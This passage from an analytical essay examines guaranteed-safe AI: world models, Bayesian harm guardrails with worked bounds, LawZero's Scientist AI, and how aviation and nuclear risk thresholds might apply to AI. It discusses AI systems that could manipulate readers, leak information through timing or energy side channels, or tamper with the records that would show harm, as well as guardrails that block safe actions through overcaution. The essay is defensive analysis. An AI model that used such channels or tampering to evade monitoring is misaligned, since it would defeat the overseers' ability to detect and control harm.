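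He is right that the problem has moved, but that is progress if the new problem is easier to solve. A model of the grid should be easier to audit than the controller, and engineers can compare it with decades of records and reuse it for the next controller. One commenter under Ammann's post, who works on guaranteed-safe AI, similarly argues that if every other part of the system has a guarantee, the remaining errors have to be in the world model or the specification, so people know where to look.

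Threat modelling has the same difficulty, because a list of what could go wrong is itself an informal model of the world. Defining the family I in the 2024 formula requires much the same list. Verification adds a calculation that people can't reliably do in their heads, such as how a storm, a failed line and a thousand commands combine. But that calculation adds little if the list is poor, so Hatfield-Dodds's advice to work on the list first seems sound.

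Dickson points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Nothing like a complete set of rules exists for physics, chemistry or biology, let alone for societies. Even if the rules existed, a proof about a real situation would need detailed data on its initial conditions, which are often harder to get than the model. Ammann quotes him as saying that the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the physical process of landing.

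### How wide the model has to be

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but she argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the real figure is 20 or 49. If a model allows a wide enough range for everything that is uncertain, the real system is one of the possibilities it covers, so a bound that holds for all of them also holds for the real system. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation. The earlier range of loss probabilities, from 0.2 to 0.3, is a small example.

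This largely answers Dickson's point about initial conditions, at least for power grids. An operator needs to know only that a district's demand lies between 400 and 450 megawatts and how fast it can change, not what every household is consuming.

The same approach fails in a chaotic system, because small differences grow. If the range of possible states doubles in width every hour, it is about a thousand times as wide after ten hours. It soon includes disasters, so no controller would pass. Ammann in effect concedes this when she restricts guaranteed-safe AI to domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She names electricity grids and supply chains as good candidates and doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots.

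Biology is harder to judge. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires a simulation of the entire human body. Ammann replies that this would be necessary only for an exact prediction, such as how often a patient will cough. To show that a virus can't infect humans, she proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that no pair can let the virus into a cell. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

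Her reply shows that Dickson asks for too much, because a safety check can be much simpler than a full simulation. But the check covers only one way of causing harm. A DNA sequence could also encode a toxin, or a virus that destroys crops, without anything entering a human cell. The check also needs a model of how each pair of proteins interacts, and that model must err on the safe side. Ammann admits that the full scheme, in which antibodies would be ready for every suspicious protein, is beyond current capabilities.

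Another of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it by adding three springs to the simulation. The springs were good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that they had no certified limit on their error. The example supports the view that simple models can work well in practice, but it doesn't show that anyone can put a sound limit on their error, which a bound on the probability of harm needs.

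Ord and colleagues warn that conservative estimates, which use the most extreme values or assumptions compatible with known data, are not enough. The software fault that empties the whole reserve isn't an extreme value of anything in the model, so even a very cautious engineer could leave it out, and no proof can show that the real grid belongs to the family.

A comment under Ammann's post, evidently by Hatfield-Dodds, dismisses the idea that anyone will find sound overapproximations that are also "non-vacuous", meaning narrow enough to be useful. In the reserve example, a range up to 0.3 gave a useful controller at a moderate price, but a range up to 0.5 ruled out every possible reserve. Whether a real domain is more like the first case or the second is an empirical question, and claiming in advance that useful overapproximations will never be found is as hard to justify as claiming that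 they always will be. There is good reason for hope with well-instrumented machines, but very little with open-ended contact with people.

Omohundro, commenting on the same post, adds that engineers can design systems so that simple models suffice. Chip makers, for instance, follow design rules that make their circuits behave as intended, so nobody has to simulate every atom. This works for equipment that engineers build themselves and could make parts of a grid easier to model, but it doesn't help engineers model the weather or the customers.

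### A model of the people who read the answers

Ammann wants to use guaranteed-safe AI to contain systems that may be able to manipulate people. The world model then has to cover how their answers could affect a reader. Another commenter asks how anyone could overapproximate human psychology.

Her post suggests a way round this. Before anyone acts on a solution, the system would have to prove that the solution is correct and that no other solution is. The system could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information, so it could not hide a message in the choice between equally good solutions. If requiring uniqueness is too strict, one could instead limit how much information the choice can carry. For the grid, the system might have to return the first of a thousand equally cheap schedules in a fixed order, for example, rather than choose freely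 among them.

The model of people then needs only the weak assumption that one bit is too little to manipulate anyone. However, a commenter points out that an observer could also learn something from how long the system takes to answer or how much energy it uses. The one-bit claim assumes that no such side channel exists, so the scheme's safety again depends on a description of a physical machine. Many useful tasks, such as writing a report, also have no unique correct answer.

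### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more broadly to people who think the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans very reliably. If such a system is possible, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.

This is less convincing than their other arguments. An AI system needs to understand only one way to cause a blackout, while a verifier has to cover all of them. The system's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form no auditor can read. And a system with a poor model of the world can still do great damage by accident.

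Their remaining reply is that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the real world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. Ammann says the same, and adds that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't clearly need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches. This defeats the strong version of Dickson's objection, which would count equally against testing. A tester who approves a chatbot after 30,000 harmless answers assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, and often nobody writes this assumption down.

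But the fact that other methods also rest on assumptions is no reason to believe a figure of 10⁻⁴ on a certificate. People also can't challenge an assumption they never noticed making. The designers of Castle Bravo had a written model that others could check, but it left out something important. In 2026, AI developers discovered that some evaluations they had believed were isolated from real systems were not. A bound that assumed this isolation would have been correctly proved but would have given no information about the actual risk.

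Run-time monitors catch some of these errors. They are useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. The comment attributed to Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but goes too far in adding that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

His other, more serious complaint in that comment is that advocates choose closed, well-understood domains and exclude natural language when they discuss whether guaranteed-safe AI is feasible. Yet they argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees, and much of that AI works in natural language. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that secure power grids, water supplies and software would leave a dangerous AI system with fewer targets. That is a good reason to build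 these applications, but each needs its own world model and none covers natural language.

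## Can the bound be estimated from data instead of proved?

People write and audit the world models described so far. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers learning one from observations instead. A computer would hold many rival theories of the environment, work out how plausible each one is given the data, and estimate the risk of each action as an AI system proposes it. A guardrail would block the action if the estimate were too high. Developers wouldn't have to write a formal safety constraint, but they would need data that carry information about harm, and the paper leaves open how to get such data.

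Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which, and in a vote that member may lose. Relying on the member who predicts the most harm is safer, because that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's. But a large committee will probably include someone who predicts harm from everything, so the method also takes into account how well each theory fits the data. The data therefore partly determine which theories count, whereas in the 2024 formula people had to decide which environments belong in the family I.

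The propositions need a few symbols:

- **τ** is a theory, which assigns probabilities to observations, and **τ₀** is the true theory.
- **D** is the data so far, consisting of t observations.
- **H** is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't.
- **x** is the context, meaning the present situation and the proposed action.
- **P(τ)** is the prior, the probability given to a theory before any data.
- **w(τ)** is the posterior P(τ | D), the theory's probability given the data. It is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to the data.
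- **h(τ)** is P(H = 1 | x, τ, D), the probability of harm if τ is true.

The guardrail needs an upper bound on h(τ₀) without knowing which theory is τ₀.

### Independent data

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two theories are the same distribution, and that someone could number the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on. It also assumes that the true theory is among them, with a prior above zero. Let κ be the "cautious" theory, the one with the largest product w(τ) × h(τ). Then, with probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which the cautious theory never understates the risk:

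h(τ₀) ≤ h(κ) for every t ≥ N

The proof is short. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds of the true theory against any given rival, and w(τ₀) tends to 1. From some point N onwards, no theory has a larger posterior than τ₀. Since κ has the largest product,

w(τ₀) × h(τ₀) ≤ w(κ) × h(κ) ≤ w(τ₀) × h(κ)

and dividing by w(τ₀) gives the result.

Suppose a grid controller wants to send extra power down an old line, which could be sound, worn or faulty. These three theories have prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Sending the power causes a blackout with probability 0.01% if the line is sound, 0.1% if it is worn and 5% if it is faulty. Engineers can run a stress test, which a sound line passes 90% of the time, a worn line 80% and a faulty line 50%.

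Before any tests, the three products are 0.006%, 0.03% and 0.5%. The faulty-line theory has the largest product, so the bound is the risk under that theory, 5%. The average risk over the three theories is 0.54%. With a limit of 1%, the cautious guardrail would block the command, while one that used the average would allow it. After ten passes in a row, the posterior of the faulty-line theory has dropped to 0.04%. The worn-line theory now has the largest product, and the bound is 0.1%. After fourteen passes, the bound falls to 0.01%.

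However, a faulty line passes ten tests in a row about one time in a thousand. The bound would then be 0.1% although the true risk is 5%. This doesn't contradict the proposition, which applies only after N. But nobody can tell from the data whether N has passed.

### Dependent data

Observations of a working grid aren't independent, because today's commands affect tomorrow's measurements. The second result therefore uses theories that assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The theories no longer have to be distinct, but the true one must still have a prior above zero.

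The proof uses Ville's inequality, the same tool that turned a danger score into a certificate. Here the score is 1/w(τ₀), where w(τ₀) is the true theory's posterior. Each new observation multiplies the score by the observation's probability under the weighted mixture of all theories, divided by its probability under τ₀. Averaged over observations drawn from τ₀, this factor is at most 1, because the mixture's probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The score therefore doesn't rise on average. It starts at 1/P(τ₀), so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δP(τ₀)) is at most δ. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δP(τ₀).

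The guardrail can then discard implausible theories without much danger of discarding the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α < δP(τ₀), then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every moment and for every proposed action:

h(τ₀) ≤ the highest h(τ) among the theories kept

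This is because a combined posterior is never more than 1, so a theory whose posterior stays above α always keeps its place.

The table applies both rules to the old line, with α = 0.004 for the second.

| Tests passed in a row | Sound | Worn | Faulty | Average risk | Bound, first rule | Bound, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.54% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 13.3% | 0.04% | 0.024% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
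| 20 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.0001% | 0.014% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 41 | 99.6% | 0.4% | about 0 | 0.010% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The second rule needs 41 passes to reach the figure that the first reaches after 14, but it has no unknown waiting period. Its bound can still be wrong. If the line is faulty (prior probability 10%), the chance that the bound is ever wrong is at most about 4% with an α of 0.004. To reduce that chance to one in 10,000, the operator needs an α just below 10⁻⁵, and the line then has to pass 92 tests in a row.

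### The prior on the truth

In the example, the operator could choose α because the least likely theory had a prior of 10%. In practice nobody knows the prior of the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true. A common choice is to halve a theory's prior for every extra bit it takes to write down. A theory that takes 100 bits would then have a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α would have to be even smaller. A useful theory of a grid would surely take far more than 100 bits. With α that low, the guardrail keeps very improbable theories for a long time, and some of them are likely to predict disaster from harmless actions.

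If the prior gives the true theory a probability of exactly zero, no amount of data will raise it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but here both are equally close, so the learner's confidence swings between them forever. A theory can also predict the observations well while being badly wrong about harm. If none of the theories includes the software fault that empties the whole reserve, the bound will leave it out, just as a hand-written model would.

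A related difficulty is that a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when sensors record it give the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. An AI system that found a way to tamper with the records could cause harm that never appears in the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if tampering itself counts as harm, the system could try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

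### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown payouts, as on a row of slot machines. Their bandit has ten arms, each with ten features that are either on or off. An arm's average reward is the number of features that are on in both the arm and a hidden pattern. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. The actual reward varies around the average with a standard deviation of 1. If it exceeds the best arm's average reward, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

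The most rewarding arm is therefore also the most dangerous, and explodes half the time. An arm averaging one point less explodes about 16% of the time, and one averaging two points less explodes about 2.3% of the time.

The experiment tested four guardrails at different thresholds over 10,000 episodes. Two followed the rules above, a third used the average risk over all theories, and a fourth used the true theory, which would normally be unknown. At low thresholds, the third and fourth guardrails prevented every death. At a threshold of 10%, even the fourth had a moderately high death rate, because the limit applies to each action separately. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of killing the agent.

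The guardrail for dependent data rejected almost all actions when α was low. For the proposition to apply here with δ = 5%, α has to be below about one in 20,000, because each theory has a prior of 1/1,024. Bengio and colleagues report rewards and deaths, but not how often the guardrails blocked safe actions. This makes the lack of deaths hard to interpret, because an episode also ended, without a death, if the guardrail rejected all ten arms. They list overcaution as their first open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would let the agent rule out theories on which every action is harmful.

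The bandit is also an easy case because, unlike a city, it has a list of theories that is certain to include the true one and is short enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly.

### When a neural network estimates the posterior

With a realistic number of theories, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate it, which makes the guardrail fast enough to use at run time. But both propositions apply to the exact posterior, and a small error in the approximation can change the bound greatly. After five passes, the faulty-line theory has a posterior of 0.69% and the bound is still 5% under either rule. If a network estimated that posterior at 0.2%, an error of about half a percentage point, both bounds would fall from 5% to 0.1%.

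Finding the cautious theory also takes a search. If the search misses the most alarming plausible theory, the bound comes out too low and the guardrail may let the action through. This is riskier than an AI system failing to find a certificate, because in that case the gatekeeper refuses deployment. The second rule is harder to approximate because it requires the whole set of plausible theories. An agent that proposes many actions could also learn which kinds of harm the network underestimates, and Bengio and colleagues list such loopholes among the problems they haven't solved.

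The approximation should improve with more computing time and may become exact in the limit. Convergence of this kind is the weakest of the three guarantees that the position paper allows. An operator who has four seconds to decide on a command needs a figure that is already valid, and a sound bound is valid within its model.

Sound bounds are possible for some narrower questions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a language model will produce a harmful answer of a given length to a given prompt. A judge, such as a larger model or a human moderator, decides what counts as harmful. The probability of each possible answer can be calculated from the model itself, so there is no unknown theory to infer. In principle, if the judge has cleared answers with a combined probability of 99%, the risk is at most 1%, even if all the remaining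 answers are harmful. For long answers, the probability is spread over too many possibilities to get a low bound by checking them one by one. Such a bound also covers only the judge's assessment of the text, not what happens after somebody acts on it.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and others proposed a larger system along these lines, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail, estimating whether another AI system's proposed action will cause harm. They describe the full version, with a more robust Bayesian world model, as a long-term aim. They also note that the probability of harm given some scenario is undefined if the scenario's probability is zero, and that estimates become unreliable when the scenario's probability is close to zero. They propose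 being conservative in such cases, which are likely to include the most unfamiliar situations.

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system (Time, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). It started with about $30 million and over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In that article, Bengio said the first aim was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train it at the scale of frontier models. He thinks this scale is necessary because a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) supports this view with proofs that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system.

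*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) contains LawZero's main theoretical result so far. It describes a network that would learn to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the network learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training would never reward the network for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the predicted odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. This baseline is much like "do nothing" in Dalrymple's specification. The guardrail would use the network's estimate of the average over theories, with a margin for error, so it would be less cautious than the 2024 rules. Before any tests, the estimate for the old line would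 start at 0.54% instead of 5%.

The 2026 paper also proves a bound, but on a different probability, namely that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would cause a specified harm with a probability above a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands by their distance from the training target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a million predictors in each band were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

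The theorem doesn't give a value for R_shell or C_bad. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which few predictors would give by chance. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible for a plot that takes hundreds of steps, but much weaker for harm that a single wrong answer can cause. The paper leaves out errors caused by too little data or computation. It also measures danger by the posterior, and leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. These omissions cover most of what could go wrong for a grid operator.

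Several parts of the design don't exist yet. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. LawZero's immediate product goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* mentions Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as a hoped-for partner.

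None of the studies on LawZero's research page tests such a guardrail. The one experimental study tests whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect disturbances to their internal activations. The models often locate the disturbed sentence with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell that it is being trained, which matters for training an honest predictor.

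## How low must the bound be to guard against catastrophe?

Nobody can judge whether 10⁻⁴ is low enough without knowing what period it covers and how many copies of the system will run. Dalrymple's sample specification, with its limit of 10⁻⁴, leaves the period open. Suppose a grid controller violates its specification with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁴ per period, independently from one period to the next. Its chance of at least one violation in ten years is then:

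| The 10⁻⁴ applies to each | Chance of a violation in ten years |
|---|---|
| Hour | 99.98% |
| Day | 31% |
| Year | 0.1% |
| Ten-year deployment | 0.01% |

For the daily figure, the calculation is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁶⁵² ≈ 31%. Risk also accumulates across copies. If 1,000 operators each deploy a controller with a risk of 10⁻⁴ per deployment, and the controllers fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

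Time isn't always the right unit for a limit on risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 in a year, or about an 11% chance. In this model, some of the hazard accumulates with each month that a dangerous model exists, and the rest with each gain in capability, however fast it comes. A developer that makes three years of progress in one year still takes on three years' worth of the risk from new capabilities, so a yearly limit that looked acceptable at the old pace may be broken at the new one.

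### When copies fail together

The 9.5% assumed independence, which nobody may be able to show. The union bound avoids this assumption. For any events A₁ to Aₙ,

P(at least one of them happens) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)

The sum can only be too high, because it counts an outcome twice if two of the events happen in it. For 1,000 deployments it gives 10%, slightly more than the 9.5% for independent failures, and it remains an upper bound however the failures are related. An operator can also divide a limit on total risk by the number of days to find the daily bound needed. Keeping the risk over ten years below 10⁻⁴ requires a daily bound of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. Keeping the combined risk across 1,000 grids below 10⁻⁴ over the same period requires a daily bound of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ for each grid.

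Now suppose the 1,000 controllers are identical and share a flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does. The chance that at least one fails drops from 9.5% to 0.01%. The average number of failures is still 0.1, but any failure now involves all 1,000 controllers. The chance that ten or more fail therefore rises from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁴.

This trade might be fair for ordinary accidents, but it is a very bad one for catastrophes, because a region without power can get help from its neighbours only if they still have power. Copies of one AI system have the same weights and probably the same errors in their world models, so we should expect shared failures. A certificate for a single grid can't rule these out, because that would take a world model that includes all the copies and whatever connects them.

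### Aircraft and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety requirements for large aircraft. Its circular on system design, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), calls for catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the corresponding probability as no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

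That limit applies to one type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from the objective for all systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or 10⁻⁹. This is an application of the union bound. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. Any one of the failure conditions would have at most about a 9% chance of causing an accident in that time, but all 100 together could cause nine.

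The 1988 circular combines numerical limits with design requirements. Designers have to assume that more failures will follow the first on the same flight, unless they show that the combination is extremely improbable, and they usually need to apply at least two fail-safe principles. The FAA's later *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how to calculate the average probability per flight hour and justify the assumptions and data behind it. No manufacturer observes a rate of 10⁻⁹ before certification, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as a target for the safety argument rather than a measured achievement.

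According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. In many industries with two limits like these, operators between them must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

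A daily bound of 10⁻⁴ for the grid controller would be about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, some 4,000 times the aviation figure. That may be reasonable if the harm is a ten-minute power cut, but it would be far too high if the harm is the collapse of a national grid in winter.

### Societal risk curves

A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit how many people one accident can kill. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying from some technology. The technology might kill one person every year, 1,000 people once every 1,000 years, or all of them once in a million years. Each person's risk is the same in all three cases, but few people would consider the cases equivalent.

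Regulators therefore also use societal risk curves, which limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. Dalrymple's call for research on the social side of the programme describes them as F-N curves, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. For example, the curve F = 10⁻³/N allows an accident with at least one death once in 1,000 years, and one with at least 1,000 deaths once in a million years. A regulator who considers large accidents disproportionately bad could choose a steeper curve, such as F = 1/N². This has the same limit at 1,000 deaths but is a thousand times stricter at a million.

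Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ per year, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 10⁻¹¹ per year, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI developer who promises to be "as safe as other industries" could therefore pick from limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

A gatekeeper could turn a curve into a list of bounds, one for each size of accident, and the verifier would have to prove them all. This would improve on the sample specification. A bound of 10⁻⁴ on the chance that anybody is harmed also limits the chance of a million deaths, but only to 10⁻⁴. If the operator tightened this single bound to 10⁻⁹ to rule out disasters, the same limit would apply to minor injuries, and probably no useful controller would pass.

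However, the curves give strange results for the largest catastrophes. For the death of all eight billion people, the first curve allows a frequency of about 10⁻¹³ per year and the steeper one about 10⁻²⁰. A verifier might derive a bound that low within a model, but the chance that the model is wrong would be far larger.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI controller for a power grid is fairly similar to an aircraft system. Its operator has failure records and can keep the design fixed while the certificate is valid, and its designers can divide a total risk budget among the parts.

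General-purpose AI has much less of this. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data on past incidents and little understanding of why the systems fail, and that companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) adds that AI is taking over decisions that people used to make by instinct, such as those in emergency response, so there is no accident record from which to derive an acceptable failure rate.

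Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, so experience with one aircraft helps predict how others of the same design will behave. But a new AI model may fail in ways that its predecessor never did.

Adversaries weaken the comparison further. An aircraft designer can often treat two failures as independent if they have no common physical cause. But if a power grid can survive losing either of two lines, an attacker who knows this will cut both.

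### Who should choose the number?

Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to settle how much risk is acceptable. Experts have no special authority over how to weigh a lower electricity bill against a rare disaster. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that society has no accepted risk tolerance for AI, which lets developers use safety-engineering terms for thresholds that nobody can verify.

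Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly choose a limit by looking at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to 10⁻⁶ per year. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set limits for AI. Companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, and they have an incentive to underestimate that risk.

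The Safeguarded AI programme set aside £3.4 million for a first phase of research on such questions. Dalrymple called for proposals on how to elicit societal risk curves from the public and on bargaining methods that combine the risk tolerances of people who can't agree. ARIA chose six teams, including one led by Markus Brill on aggregating safety preferences and one led by Aviv Ovadya on deliberation about specifications.

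*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests voting on numerical limits with methods based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or strategic votes. If five people propose limits of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², the median is 10⁻⁵, and the most cautious voter can't lower it by asking for 10⁻³⁰ instead. But that voter may live next to the plant and face more of the risk, which the median doesn't take into account. The median also doesn't determine which harms the limit should cover, and choosing measures and thresholds together remains an open problem.

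The "disapproval veto core" in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy, Brill and others, 2026) gives minorities more protection. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. A group that makes up x% of the voters can then block any option that all its members reject and rank in their bottom x%. Suppose 100 people, 25 of whom depend on medical equipment at home, consider ten safety policies for a power grid. If those 25 all reject the same two policies and rank them last, they can block both, even if the other 75 people approve of them. A rule that only counted approvals would let both policies through at any threshold up to 75%.

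This is sensible for a known group of customers, but it doesn't help voters understand what a probability of 10⁻⁸ means. A global catastrophe would also kill people who had no vote. Koessler and colleagues note that limits for AI may need to count harm anywhere in the world.

Frontier developers rarely use limits on risk. They mostly define capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and add safeguards when a model reaches one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds these thresholds ad hoc and inconsistent, and proposes common risk thresholds instead. Koessler and colleagues would use limits on risk mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. Guaranteed-safe AI tries to supply reliable estimates, so if it works in some domain, there would be less reason not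 to base release decisions on them there.

Developers also tend to measure only the risk a system adds to some baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. On the grid, if each new controller may add 10⁻⁴ to the risk of the one it replaces, ten replacements can add 10⁻³ even though each one passed. The operator should keep comparing new controllers with the original baseline, or set a limit on the total risk.

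### When a small bound would be enough

Suppose a country accepts a 10⁻⁴ chance per century that any of its AI systems causes a catastrophe, and it runs 10,000 such systems. By the union bound, it is enough to prove a bound of 10⁻⁸ per century for each system, or 10⁻¹⁰ per year. Aviation standards would allow a single failure condition on an aircraft that never landed almost 90,000 times that annual probability. A proof could in principle establish a bound this low.

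The argument works only if the bounds cover everything that could contribute to a catastrophe. Two controllers may each be safe alone but rely on the same emergency reserve, so each one's world model has to include the other. The bounds also have to cover a long enough period. Koessler and colleagues observe that a one-year limit would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

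A society that plans to keep using advanced AI also needs its bounds to become stricter over time. A constant risk of 10⁻⁴ per year adds up to about 1% over a century and 63% over 10,000 years. If the yearly risk starts at 10⁻⁴ and halves every decade, the total stays below about 0.2% however long the systems run.

### Harms that nobody specified

A low bound on the probability of blackouts doesn't limit the chance that a controller leaks customers' data or that engineers forget how to run the grid by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A handwritten rule about blackouts is at level 3, which covers limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Level 6 would cover safety comprehensively but would take considerable effort.

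Defenders can reply that preventing catastrophe doesn't require level 7. It is easier to specify that a city must not lose power for a week than to specify a good life for its residents, and several specifications can apply at once. This reply is convincing for disasters with a clear physical outcome, but less so for gradual ones. Ammann worries that institutions might absorb AI in a way that removes people's means of keeping those institutions aligned with their interests. This could happen without any single command violating a specification. She treats it as a problem of accountability and institutional design, not one that a certificate can solve.

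### Very large losses

A 10⁻⁴ chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A 10⁻⁹ chance still amounts to eight, and the number is far higher if it includes the future generations who would never live. On this reasoning, even a very small probability of harm is unacceptable if the possible loss is large enough.

The argument is a good reason to reject 10⁻⁴ as a limit for human extinction. But if it ruled out every positive probability of extinction, it would rule out every course of action, including leaving the system switched off, since people might then face a pandemic or a war without its help. The useful comparison is between the risks of the available options. Bounds can help, although it is hard to compare an upper bound for one option with a rough guess for another. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear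 plants meet standards at least as strict. For systems that could do far more damage than any aircraft, a societal risk curve would require much stricter standards.

### Developers without a gatekeeper

Suppose ten developers build systems that could cause a global catastrophe. Nine have proved that their risk is at most 10⁻⁶ per year, and the tenth uses no gatekeeper and has a risk of 1% per year. The total risk is about 1% per year, and it would still be about 1% if the other nine reduced theirs to zero. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that technical solutions aren't sufficient unless developers adopt them globally.

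One response is to make limits compulsory. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities to which Dalrymple contributed, suggests that even competitors have an interest in sharing well-defined risk thresholds, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. But a shared threshold has to be enforced, and the enforced limit may be lax. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario in which outside assessors estimate the risk posed by each of three companies and the government caps it, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These figures are illustrative inputs taken from another group's judgements, so they aren't evidence of the actual risk, but they show that the total risk can still be intolerable when every company is capped.

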